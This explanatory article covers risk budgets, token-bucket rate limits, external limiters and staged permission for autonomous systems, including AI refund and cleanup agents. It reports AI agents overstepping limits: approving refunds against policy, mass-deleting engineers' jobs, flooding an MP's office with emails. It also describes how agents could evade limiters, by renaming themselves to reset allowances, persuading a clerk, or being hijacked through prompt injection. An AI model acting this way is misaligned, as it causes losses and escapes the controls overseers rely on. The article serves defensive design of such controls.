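# Risk Budgets and Rate Limits for Autonomous Systems

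## What is a risk budget or a rate limit for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a chemical plant's controller, an autopilot, a trading program and an AI agent that answers customer complaints. A risk budget is a fixed total of expected or possible harm that such a system may use up before it must stop or ask a person. A rate limit caps how many actions the system may take, or how much change it may make, per unit of time. Both limit the harm a run of bad decisions can do before people find out and step in, but neither improves the decisions themselves. Factories, airlines, stock exchanges and drug trials all use some version of them. Software companies use a similar measure called an error budget, which is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows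 in a period.

An online shop might let an AI agent handle its refunds. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and calls a payment service to send the money back. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions in which people know, or reasonably believe, that it is safe. Here, those conditions are ordinary orders and the kinds of complaint that staff have already watched it handle. Its action scale is how much one action, or a burst of actions, can change. A typical refund is 50 dollars, and two hundred of them in a minute come to 10,000 dollars. The limiter is a small program, separate from the agent, that sits between it and the payment service, counts refunds and blocks any that go over the limit.

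Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to the Korean news site Digital Today.

### Four kinds of limit

The bluntest limit is a ban. The shop might forbid refunds to any card except the one that paid. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, recommends banning some actions, such as controlling weapons, to bound an agent's "operational envelope". A ban also blocks every legitimate use of the action. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), Anthropic engineer Malhotra says that when an agent loses permission to delete things, a legitimate deletion usually comes up and a person goes back to pressing Enter on its behalf.

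A cap on size allows an action but limits how large each instance can be. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives two refund rules of roughly this kind: no refund may exceed the purchase price, and each order can be refunded at most once. Together they limit the shop's loss to the total value of its orders. For a shop with a million orders, that limit is too high to offer much protection.

A rate cap limits how fast an agent can act. With a cap of ten refunds an hour, a fault that would have emptied the account in a morning takes weeks to do so. But an agent that wrongly issues nine 50-dollar refunds an hour, day and night, never reaches the cap and pays out 324,000 dollars in thirty days. Only a cap on the running total prevents this, but used alone, it allows the whole amount to be spent in the first minute. A cap on the total that resets every month is in effect a rate limit with a long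 window. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) recommends short windows to limit bursts and longer ones to limit campaigns.

Company payment cards already combine all four kinds of limit. The card interface of the payments firm Stripe, as Tessl reproduces it, lets a company block categories of merchant and set spending limits per payment, per day, week, month or year, and for all time. Where limits overlap, the most restrictive one applies, according to Stripe's *spending controls* documentation.

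Limits on volume matter most where each action looks harmless. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) tested six AI assistants on recovering a £350 train fare after the claims deadline had passed, with simulated recipients answering all the mail. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. One email to an MP about a train fare is unremarkable, so it is not obvious how a ban or a size cap would apply, but a cap of three messages a week to any one recipient would have stopped the flood to the MP's office early. Each model was run only once, and the user's instruction was to try everything, so the test is better evidence that such floods happen than of how often they do.

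### The token bucket

Most rate limiters are some form of token bucket, a device from computer networking. (Its tokens are permits to act, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that language models process.) It has two settings, a capacity and a refill rate, and works like this:

1. The bucket starts full.
2. Tokens flow in at the refill rate. When the bucket is full, the overflow is lost.
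3. Each action costs a token. If the bucket holds one, the limiter removes it and lets the action through.
4. If the bucket holds less than one, the limiter blocks the action and leaves the contents alone.

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, while a data packet arrives every millisecond, three times as fast as the bucket refills.

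| Arrival (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens just before | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Tokens just after | 3 | 2⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Result | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | blocked |

The limit is designed to let five packets through before it takes effect, because real work arrives unevenly. A rule of exactly one action every three milliseconds would restrict a sender that ran a little late and then caught up. The drawback is that a faulty system can also send five packets before it is limited.

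### The largest loss before anyone reacts

The bucket is attractive for safety mainly because its worst case is easy to calculate. Each action uses a token. The bucket starts with at most *B* tokens and gains at most *rt* more in time *t*, where *r* is the refill rate. The system can therefore take at most *B + rt* actions by time *t*, whatever it does and however it times its requests.

Now suppose that the agent goes wrong with a full bucket and that every refund it issues from then on is a mistake. The reaction time runs from the first wrong refund until somebody has noticed and stopped the agent. (Control engineers speak of feedback delay, the time between an action and the moment its effect is observed and can be corrected.) Then:

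largest loss = (bucket size + refill rate × reaction time) × loss per action

If a bucket holds 20 refunds and refills at 10 an hour, each refund is 50 dollars, and operators take 6 hours to react, the agent can lose at most (20 + 10 × 6) × 50 = 4,000 dollars. Without a limiter, an agent issuing one refund every two seconds would lose 540,000 dollars in the same 6 hours.

The two terms in the brackets need different remedies. The system can lose the first 1,000 dollars in seconds, however closely staff watch it, so only a smaller bucket would reduce that loss. It loses the other 3,000 dollars at 500 an hour, so halving the reaction time saves 1,500.

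When an agent acts at machine speed, the number of actions a rate limit lets through depends almost entirely on the size of the bucket rather than its refill rate. Malhotra's talk opens with a cleanup agent that tried to delete a few unused computing jobs. One stage of its command came out empty, which removed the filter, so the command matched everything. It deleted about 200 jobs belonging to some 20 engineers in 90 seconds. A bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 10 an hour gains a quarter of a token in that time, so it would have let 20 deletions through. Malhotra estimates that a realistic limit would have let through a few tens.

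The formula assumes that the size limit caps the loss per action. It also assumes that all agents share one bucket, since ten agents with a bucket each can lose ten times as much. Finally, somebody has to react, because the bound keeps growing until they do. A second bucket helps with the slow leak. The textbook pairs a small bucket that refills quickly, to limit the peak rate, with a large one that refills slowly, to limit the average. Suppose the shop adds a bucket of 60 that refills at 2 an hour and counts every refund against both buckets. If the leak goes unnoticed for a week, the original bucket alone would allow 1,700 refunds, or 85,000 dollars. The second bucket cuts that to 396 refunds, or 19,800 dollars.

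A breaker that halts the agent once losses reach some threshold can act too late, because it counts losses that have already happened, whereas a bucket deducts for each action beforehand. Mohammadi simulated a breaker on a group of purchasing agents. When the breaker registered losses instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerated amount. With a lag of fifty time steps, which was as long as the burst of buying, the final loss was 2.2 times the tolerated amount.

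### Why the limiter sits outside the agent

The shop could save some engineering by writing "issue no more than ten refunds an hour" into the agent's instructions, but whatever corrupts the agent's judgement about refunds may also corrupt its compliance with that instruction. A customer might plant text in a complaint that hijacks the agent (a prompt injection), or the agent might lose count. Malhotra reports that one line of written guidance, telling an agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations, works about 80 percent of the time. That is useful for guidance, but a hard limit has to be more reliable.

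Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that people want agents because they are flexible and find ways around obstacles, but that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by constraining how they reason. A fixed rule at the agent's only exit holds however the agent reasons. AWS sells such an exit, so Brooker has a commercial interest here, but Malhotra reached much the same design after seeing 200 jobs vanish.

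The rule works only if the agent cannot bypass it. In the scheme described in *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), the model never holds the credentials for the refund or payment service. It can only propose a refund, which a separate executor either carries out or doesn't. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, makes the same point about money spent on the models themselves. A program can always bypass a limit in the customer's code by not going through that code. A cap set by the provider is stronger, but it covers only that provider and cannot divide the allowance among several agents in one session.

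The limiter must also identify the agent whose tokens each call uses. If agents choose their own names, one that has used up its allowance can get a full one by changing its name. In Malhotra's design, a proxy program relays every outgoing call and labels it with an identity that the agent cannot edit. Any jobs the agent starts inherit the same identity.

Because the limiter is separate from the agent, it has very little information for judging the agent's actions. On a busy day, it will block good refunds as readily as bad ones. It also can't limit actions that don't pass through it. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that an agent could email a person and persuade them to take the forbidden action instead. If an agent persuaded a clerk to issue a refund this way, a counter on the payment service would attribute the refund to the clerk.

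### What every scheme has to settle

Whoever sets a limit has to choose its unit. Tarjan explains in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that ordinary rate limiters are meant to keep one heavy user from taking down a service, so they count requests. But the number of requests is a poor measure of harm. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes lower limits for actions that change something than for actions that only read, and still lower limits for the most resource-intensive changes. The shop would do better to count dollars. A bucket of 1,000 dollars that refills at 500 an hour gives the same 4,000-dollar bound as before, and the agent gains nothing by splitting one large refund into ten small ones. Mohammadi would count the loss likely to remain after every attempt at recovery, so a cancelled draft order would use almost none of the budget and a signed long-term contract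 would use a lot. That is the right quantity in principle, but someone has to estimate it. Stripe warns that even a plain dollar limit on a card can be exceeded when tips and fees are posted after a payment.

The shop can calculate the budget's size and refill from the formula once it knows how much loss it can tolerate and how long its staff take to notice a problem. It then has to decide who may change these limits. After the deletions, a team neighbouring Malhotra's capped deletes per hour and built an emergency override that will not run inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person. In Mohammadi's design, an approver never enlarges the budget but issues a separate, recorded allowance, which shows that a person chose the extra risk.

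Finally, the safe default is what the system does when the limiter blocks an action. Networks delay the excess packet, drop it, or mark it and send it anyway. Delay is a bad choice for a faulty refund agent because the queued wrong refunds still go out one by one as the tokens return. Pausing the agent is safer, and so is having it draft refunds for a person to approve, provided the drafts don't pile up. Shavit and colleagues warned that people who must quickly approve many decisions lose the ability to consider each one.

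These settings can change, and the central idea of the subject is that permission should shrink when evidence about the system is weak, or when its effects build up faster than anyone can observe and correct them. An agent in its first week would get a smaller bucket than one with a year of audited refunds. The same agent would get a slower refill on a Friday evening than on a Monday morning. If nobody checks on it for 60 hours, the original settings allow a loss of 31,000 dollars, and the shop has to cut the refill from ten refunds an hour to one to hold the loss at 4,000 dollars.

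## Why must actions be smaller when effects build up faster than they can be observed?

The Friday-evening cut to the refund agent's refill rate is based on the assumption that a wrong refund costs 50 dollars whether staff find it in an hour or on Monday. Some effects instead grow while nobody is watching, so they do far more damage when they are found late.

"Fast feedback" has two common meanings, with opposite consequences for how large an action can be. It can mean that information about results comes back quickly, which permits larger actions because people can correct a mistake before it has done much. It can also mean a self-reinforcing loop, in which an effect enlarges its own cause and errors grow by themselves. In a bank run, for example, each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing. The faster such a loop runs, the smaller any action that might start it has to be.

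How much an effect grows within one feedback delay matters more than the speed of growth or the speed of observation alone. A fault that doubles every day is easy to handle if staff check hourly, but hopeless if they check monthly.

### Correcting an error late

Suppose a controller keeps a tank at a target temperature. It measures the error *x*, the number of degrees above target, and cools the tank at a speed of *K* times *x*. *K* is the gain, meaning how strongly a controller reacts to a given error. At a gain of 0.1 per minute, a tank that is 10 degrees too hot starts cooling at 1 degree per minute. If each reading affects the cooling only after a delay *T*, the error changes at this rate:

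dx/dt = −K · x(t − T)

Without a delay, the error shrinks toward zero at any gain, and faster at higher gains. When readings are delayed, the controller keeps cooling after the tank has reached its target. The tank gets too cold, the controller corrects that late too, and at a high enough gain each swing is larger than the last.

The limit is the gain at which the swings neither shrink nor grow:

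1. Try a steady swing, x = sin(ωt), where ω sets how fast it goes back and forth. Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt).
2. The delayed correction is −K sin(ωt − ωT), which expands to −K cos(ωT) sin(ωt) + K sin(ωT) cos(ωt).
3. The two agree at every moment only if cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = K sin(ωT).
4. The smallest solution is ωT = π/2, which makes ω equal to K, so K × T = π/2.

The loop is therefore stable only if K × T is below π/2, or about 1.57. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives a fuller derivation of this textbook result. With a delay of 10 minutes, the gain must stay below 0.157 per minute. Just under that limit, the tank still swings many times, in cycles of about 40 minutes, before it settles. To avoid overshooting, K × T must not exceed 1/e, or about 0.37, which here means a gain of at most 0.037 per minute.

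Doubling the delay halves the permitted gain, but some gain works for any delay, because the tank's error stays constant when the controller does nothing. A system that settles by itself is even easier to control. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that such a system has no maximum delay, since it stays stable even when the controller does nothing.

### When the error also grows

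Now suppose that the tank holds a reaction that gives off more heat the hotter it gets. Left alone, the error grows at a rate *a*:

dx/dt = a · x(t) − K · x(t − T)

Patience no longer works. The gain has to exceed *a*, or the growth outruns the correction. It still has an upper limit because of overshooting, and the same trial swing shows where that is. The terms now match only if a = K cos(ωT) and ω = K sin(ωT). Dividing one by the other gives

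a × T = ωT / tan(ωT)

For angles between zero and π/2, the tangent is always larger than the angle, so the right-hand side is always below 1. As a × T rises towards 1, the highest workable gain falls towards the lowest workable gain, which is *a*. The two limits are equal when a × T = 1, and proportional control then fails at every gain.

An error that doubles every 10 minutes grows at a rate of 0.069 per minute (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 10). The limits on the gain, per minute, are then:

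| Feedback delay (minutes) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest gain that works | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 | none |
| Highest gain that works | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.116 | 0.072 | none |
| Highest gain if the error did not grow | 1.57 | 0.31 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.105 |

The cutoff is 14.4 minutes, but the workable range becomes too narrow to be practical well before that. At 14 minutes, a controller would have to keep its gain between 0.0693 and 0.0725.

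A more sophisticated controller can do better, within limits. For an example system with a growth rate a of 0.1081, *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives 18.3 time units as the longest delay that any linear controller can tolerate, about twice 1/a (9.3). By the same rule, if an error doubles every 10 minutes, the delay can be at most about 29 minutes. The rule applies to a controller that must work at every delay from zero up to the maximum. A controller that knows its delay exactly and has a good model of the tank can exceed the limit by predicting the present state from the old reading. But the growth also magnifies any mistake in that reading, by a factor of eight in 30 minutes.

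Balancing a stick on a fingertip is an everyday example. According to *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021), a controller that reacts to a pendulum's angle and speed can hold it upright only if the delay is below √(2l/g), the time a dropped object takes to fall the pendulum's length *l* under gravitational acceleration *g*. The limit is 0.45 seconds for a one-metre pendulum and 0.14 seconds for a ten-centimetre one. Human reactions take roughly 0.2 seconds, so people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

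### Growth and the loss bound

Growth also changes the refund agent's loss bound, which so far has risen in a straight line with the reaction time. Suppose that whoever receives a wrong refund passes the trick on to others, and that the damage from each refund doubles every two hours in places the limiter does not count. With a bucket of size *B*, a refill rate *r* and a reaction time *t*, the bound becomes

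largest loss = (B · e^(at) + r · (e^(at) − 1) / a) × loss per action

With the shop's original settings and a six-hour reaction time, the bound rises from 4,000 dollars to about 18,100. To get back to 4,000, the shop has to cut both the bucket and the refill rate to less than a quarter of their original values. Halving the reaction time now lowers the bound by about 12,600 dollars instead of 1,500.

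The simplest reason for smaller actions is that their effects can grow before anyone discovers them. An effect's size at discovery is its original size multiplied by the growth in between, so a smaller action leaves a smaller effect. In the 2006 TGN1412 drug trial, staff dosed the volunteers minutes apart, so each received the drug before reactions in the previous one could appear.

The limiter's effect depends on whether the feedback loop runs through it. If each wrong refund prompts two more false claims to the same agent, the claims may multiply, but the agent still can't pay more than ten an hour once its bucket is empty, so total refunds grow linearly instead of exponentially. If the loop runs outside the limiter, as with the shared trick, the limiter controls only how many times the loop is started.

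### The nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor depends on a self-reinforcing loop. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Power stays level when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last.

MIT's lecture notes *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects* explain why people can control a fission chain reaction at all. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear almost instantly and cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. No person or machine could control a chain reaction that fast. But in a typical light-water reactor, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons are delayed because they come from fragments that take an average of 12.2 seconds to decay. These delayed neutrons raise the average neutron lifetime to 0.079 seconds, almost 800 times that of a prompt neutron.

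Reactivity is the fraction by which the neutron population changes per generation, and engineers measure it in dollars. One dollar equals the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, here 0.0065. An MIT example follows 10,000 neutrons through one generation. At 50 cents of reactivity, they produce 9,968 prompt neutrons and 65 delayed ones. The prompt neutrons alone don't replace the original 10,000, so the population can't grow until the delayed ones appear. At $1.50, there are 10,032 prompt neutrons, so the population grows before the delayed ones appear. A reactor at or above one dollar is called prompt critical.

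The reactor period is the time in which power multiplies by *e*, or about 2.7. The figures below for 50 cents and $1.50 follow from MIT's equations. The others are worked examples from MIT, the US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, and a training page of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The examples' assumptions about the reactor differ slightly.

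| Reactivity | 10 cents | 36 cents | 50 cents | $1.50 | $1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor period | 90 s | 18 s | 10 s | 0.03 s | 0.012 s |
| Source | MIT | DOE | MIT's equations | MIT's equations | IAEA, adjusted |

(The IAEA page gives 0.005 seconds by treating every neutron as prompt. Subtracting the delayed share gives 0.012.)

Tripling the reactivity from 50 cents to $1.50 makes power grow more than 300 times faster. At 10 cents, power rises by about 12 percent in the time it takes a control system with a ten-second response to act. At $1.50, the system would have to finish responding within a few hundredths of a second, which is faster than any control rod moves, so only physics inside the core can stop the rise. According to the IAEA page, some research reactors, called TRIGA, go prompt critical on purpose to produce a short pulse. Their special fuel loses reactivity as it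 heats up, which ends the pulse without a controller.

MIT's safety rule is therefore to keep reactivity to a small fraction of a dollar, so that delayed neutrons always determine how fast power changes. Instruments can't measure reactivity directly, so most operating procedures instead limit how fast power may rise, which is a rate limit on the effect rather than on the action.

The speed of the action matters too. In one of MIT's examples, an operator adds reactivity at one cent per second for ten seconds. The reactor period goes from 45 seconds just before the operator stops to 90 seconds just after, although the core holds the same ten cents of reactivity. When the operator later starts to remove the reactivity, power keeps rising for another ten seconds.

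The safe size of an action also depends on the margin, the distance between the present state and the edge of the operating envelope. A sudden step of 20 cents of reactivity multiplies a reactor's power by 1.25 almost at once. This is harmless at 10 percent of the allowed power, where it raises power to 12.5 percent, but at 90 percent it raises power to 112.5 percent, which is over the limit.

### Charging an agent's changes to one budget

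A tank's controller keeps the same rule all day. An AI agent that runs a process can retune its settings, switch strategies, call slow outside tools and rearrange its own workflow while the process is going on. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, work out how much of this a control loop can stand. They start from the rate at which the system would return to its target if the agent changed nothing about itself. Each kind of change then uses up part of that rate, and they prove that the system is stable as long as some of it is left:

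return rate > adaptation + changes of goal + delay + switching + reconfiguration

The adaptation charge is the speed at which the agent retunes itself, multiplied by how sensitive the system is to retuning. The delay charge is the agent's total waiting time, including reasoning and tool calls, multiplied by how sensitive the system is to delay. Each switch of strategy can multiply the error by up to some factor, and the switching charge is the logarithm of that factor, divided by the average time between switches. The charge for reconfiguring the workflow is calculated the same way as the switching charge.

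Eslami and Yu simulated a two-variable system without a language model. In one case, the agent retuned slowly, switched every 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. In the other, it retuned more than 20 times as fast, switched every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds.

| | Calm | Restless |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
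| Switching and reconfiguration | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The calm system settled and the restless one diverged. The scheme is useful because it quantifies trade-offs. For example, the calm agent's remaining budget of 0.217 would allow another 0.087 seconds of delay, after which it would have to switch less often if a tool became slower. If separate agents control the different terms, none can check the total alone, so Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor.

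The two cases are weak evidence because the system that failed used almost nine times its budget, and a much cruder rule would also have predicted its failure. A comparison that used switching alone tested conditions closer to the stability limit. The theory guaranteed stability if switches were at least 1.30 seconds apart on average. The simulated boundary was close to that, though the paper gives it as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. A boundary of 1.35 seconds would slightly violate the guarantee, so the constants used to calculate the 1.30 figure may be only approximate.

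The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a system can exceed its budget and still be stable. The biggest practical obstacle is that somebody has to estimate the sensitivities, which Eslami and Yu concede may be hard for decisions made by language models. Until then, the inequality is useful for identifying what to slow down when delay increases, but not for setting a deployed agent's actual limits.

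### Punishment that arrives late

Delay can also destabilise a population of agents that respond to a regulator. In Itkin's model of delayed punishment, agents benefit from breaking the rules, and an institution punishes them according to how much rule-breaking it saw some time ago. Near the balance point, the model reduces to the tank equation. The gain in that equation depends on how sharply the institution reacts once rule-breaking passes a threshold, so a sharper reaction makes the system unstable at a shorter delay.

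Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each condition. These were simple programs, again with no language model. Fixed agents ignored the alarm. Reactive agents broke more rules whenever the alarm was low and had no memory. Learning agents kept a table of which actions had paid off. The percentages are the share of runs that ended in "runaway":

| Delay (steps) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
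|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning agents | 10% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Reactive agents | 0% | 80% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

A run counted as "runaway" if the share of agents openly breaking the rules rose above 40 percent at any point in its second half. That is a strong word for what happened, since the share swung up and down within bounds and its average over that half never exceeded 30 percent. The exact runaway rates depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 percent instead of 40, the rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 falls to 64 percent. The order of the three agent types stayed the same at every cutoff that Itkin tried.

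Sharper punishment made things worse, as the equation predicts. In a separate test on learning agents with a delay of 15 steps, runaway rose from 16 percent of runs under the gentlest response to 64 percent under the sharpest. Itkin also tried a regulator that learned from experience but received the same delayed information. Runaway fell from 32 to 20 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

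For anyone designing a limiter, the result is a warning about automatic tightening. A limiter that clamps down hard on an old alarm, and relaxes as soon as the alarm clears, can set off swings in agents that exploit the quiet periods. A fixed cap avoids this because it does not react at all. (Even a fixed limit on the speed of change can cause oscillation when it sits inside a control loop, because it adds delay of its own.)

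### Verification that arrives late

Groups of language models often include a verifier that checks the others' claims, and its corrections take time. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this as a control loop that runs in rounds. Each agent's belief is a number that moves towards its neighbours' beliefs. The verifier then subtracts a fraction of the error that the agent had *d* rounds earlier. In the hardest case, where the group has almost no other pull towards the truth, the loop is stable only if that fraction is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

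| Age of the error (rounds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stable correction per round | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.285 |

For long delays, this limit is almost exactly the tank's limit of π/2 divided by the delay, with half a round added to the delay. A verifier that tries to remove all of a two-round-old error at once will therefore make the group's errors grow. In a simulation of ten connected nodes, with corrections that levelled off for large errors, oscillation began within 2 percent of the predicted limit, the smallest difference the test could measure.

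Itkin also tested six language models (7 to 35 billion parameters, where their names give a size) on eight numerical questions. An external program calculated a correction of half the error and told the agents to follow it. A correction of half is well below the limit when the error is current, but well above it when the error is five rounds old. The group's estimate overshot the truth in both directions in 0 to 4 percent of runs with current errors, depending on the model, and in 58 to 100 percent with old errors. This shows that language models will pass on the instability of a controller they have been told to obey, but not that an ordinary verifier, which writes comments in plain language, acts like that controller.

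In a larger study that came closer to ordinary use, Itkin tested whether delayed verification made the share of wrong answers swing more. One model answered 400 factual questions in groups of three agents, alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. A verifier saw either current answers or answers from five rounds earlier. The agents declined to answer so often that the data were consistent with either an increase or a decrease in the swings. The September 2026 revision of the paper corrected an off-by-one error in how earlier experiments had counted the delay and withdrew one earlier interpretation of the results. It is still unknown whether late verification destabilises language models in ordinary use.

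## How can permission be made to grow with evidence?

The refund agent's loss bound doesn't depend on the agent's record. To give a proven agent a higher limit than a new one, the shop needs to know how much a clean record proves and how much larger the next stage can be. Software teams face the same questions in a canary release, when they send a new version to a few users first.

### What a clean record proves

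Suppose auditors check the agent's first 300 refunds and find no mistakes. An agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong still has a 22 percent chance of producing that record. A cautious shop therefore asks how high the error rate could plausibly be. The usual answer is the rate *p* at which *n* clean trials in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean refunds, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 1 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They advised using it for more than 30 patients, since the approximation is less accurate with fewer.

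Two controllers with the same success rate can have very different upper bounds on their failure rates. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. The equation above gives an upper bound of 26 percent for the first controller's failure rate and 1.5 percent for the second's.

Showing that a system rarely causes disasters takes a very long record. US drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that a type of self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it does no worse than those drivers. Companies can't drive that far before putting their cars on sale, so they have to expand while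 the evidence is still incomplete.

### How large the next stage can be

Suppose the shop will accept an average of one mistake in the next stage if the agent's error rate is as high as the bound. After *n* refunds without a mistake, the bound is 3/*n*, so the next stage can contain *n*/3 refunds, a third as many as the agent has issued so far.

| Clean refunds so far | 300 | 400 | 533 | 711 | 948 |
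|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on error rate | 1.00% | 0.75% | 0.56% | 0.42% | 0.32% |
| Size of next stage | 100 | 133 | 178 | 237 | 316 |

Permission grows geometrically, by about a third per stage, so after eight stages the record is ten times its original length. An organization that accepts only a tenth of an expected mistake per stage extends its record by 3.3 percent each time and needs about 70 stages to reach the same length.

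If the first mistake ends the growth, eight stages with one expected mistake each will lead to far fewer than eight mistakes in total, because an agent bad enough to make several mistakes in a large stage would probably have made one in an earlier, smaller stage. An agent that errs once in 10,000 refunds makes about 1.2 mistakes on average by the end of the stage where its first mistake occurs. An agent that errs once in 100,000 makes about the same number but reaches a later stage first.

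This holds only if the shop learns of mistakes before the next stage begins. Each stage of delay multiplies the expected total by 4/3, so if the shop learns of mistakes eight stages late, it should expect about 12. If customers take a month to complain, the shop should count a refund as clean only once it is a month old.

The next cases also have to resemble the past ones. Three hundred clean refunds for books are weak evidence about refunds for plane tickets, and three hundred 5-dollar refunds are weak evidence about 5,000-dollar ones, which attract better fraudsters. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a slightly easier setting, where 9 percent of scenarios are adverse instead of 14 percent. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, a deliberately pessimistic calculation gives 84.4 percent confidence in the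 vehicle's safety. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9 percent, and further old scenarios add almost nothing.

The shop could keep a separate record for each kind of refund, but the bounds would be looser. With ten kinds and 30 clean refunds of each, the upper bound for each kind is 10 percent, while the pooled record gives 1 percent. All ten rates are very unlikely to be at their upper bounds together. Combining the bounds therefore gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5 percent level implies, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

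For staged growth, Bishop and colleagues calculate the chance of completing a given amount of future driving without an accident, rather than bounding the failure rate. A simple version of the calculation assumes that every failure rate is equally likely at the start. After *n* trials without an accident, the chance of *m* more is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each kilometre counts as a trial, 1,000 kilometres without an accident give a 91 percent chance of another 100 and a 50 percent chance of another 1,000.

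Bishop and colleagues distrust convenient starting assumptions like this one because assessors cannot justify them. In their method, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculate the risk for the most pessimistic case consistent with those beliefs. The result is a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving before the risk of an accident exceeds the accepted level. Each accident-free mile extends the horizon. But a larger fleet covers the same distance in fewer months, so a company that expands too fast can reach the horizon before its record justifies more driving.

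### Checking after every trial

The rule of three remains valid under repeated checking if the first failure permanently ends the growth in permission. An agent that errs on 1 in 100 refunds must process 300 in a row without an error before the rule's upper bound falls below its true error rate. It gets only one attempt and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

Most real schemes let an agent try again after a failure, and repeated checking then breaks the guarantee. Suppose the shop restarts the count after each mistake and promotes the agent at its first clean run of 300. The same agent is now certain to pass eventually, after an average of about 1,900 refunds, 19 of them wrong.

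A bound that allows for some mistakes has the same weakness. The ordinary 95 percent bound falls to 1 percent after 300 refunds with no mistakes, 475 with one, 630 with two, 776 with three or 916 with four. If the shop picks one of these tests in advance, an agent with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the shop tries all five and accepts any pass, the chance is 12 percent. If it keeps checking forever, the agent will eventually pass by chance.

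Alpha-spending treats the 5 percent as a budget, and the shop decides beforehand how much of it each check may use. Alpha is the statistician's symbol for the chance of a false positive, which here is an undeserved promotion. With five checks at 1 percent each, the total chance of an undeserved promotion cannot exceed 5 percent, but the first check requires 459 clean refunds instead of 300. If permission is to keep growing with no planned end, the shop can allow 2.5 percent for the first check and halve the allowance at each later one, so that the 5 percent never runs out. At check number *k*, the bound for a clean record is then about (3 + 0.7k)/n instead of 3/n.

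An anytime-valid test does away with the schedule. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the agent's error rate is below 1 percent:

1. Each correct refund multiplies the gambler's money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
2. Each wrong refund divides it by five.
3. The shop promotes the agent if the money ever reaches 20 dollars.

If the true error rate is exactly 1 percent, the game is fair, and at any higher rate the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair or losing game with one dollar has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. The shop can therefore check the results after every refund and still keep the chance of promoting an agent with an error rate of 1 percent or higher to at most 5 percent. Promotion takes 373 correct refunds if the agent makes no mistakes,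 and 200 more for each mistake. An agent that errs once in 500 refunds will usually make up for one mistake before the next, but one that errs once in 50 will fall further behind.

### Paying for experiments out of earnings

A system can also earn the right to experiment by doing well at its ordinary work. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 percent below its present revenue. (A bandit problem, a term that comes from slot machines, is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs.) They define a budget:

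budget = total earned so far − 90% of what the usual page would have earned

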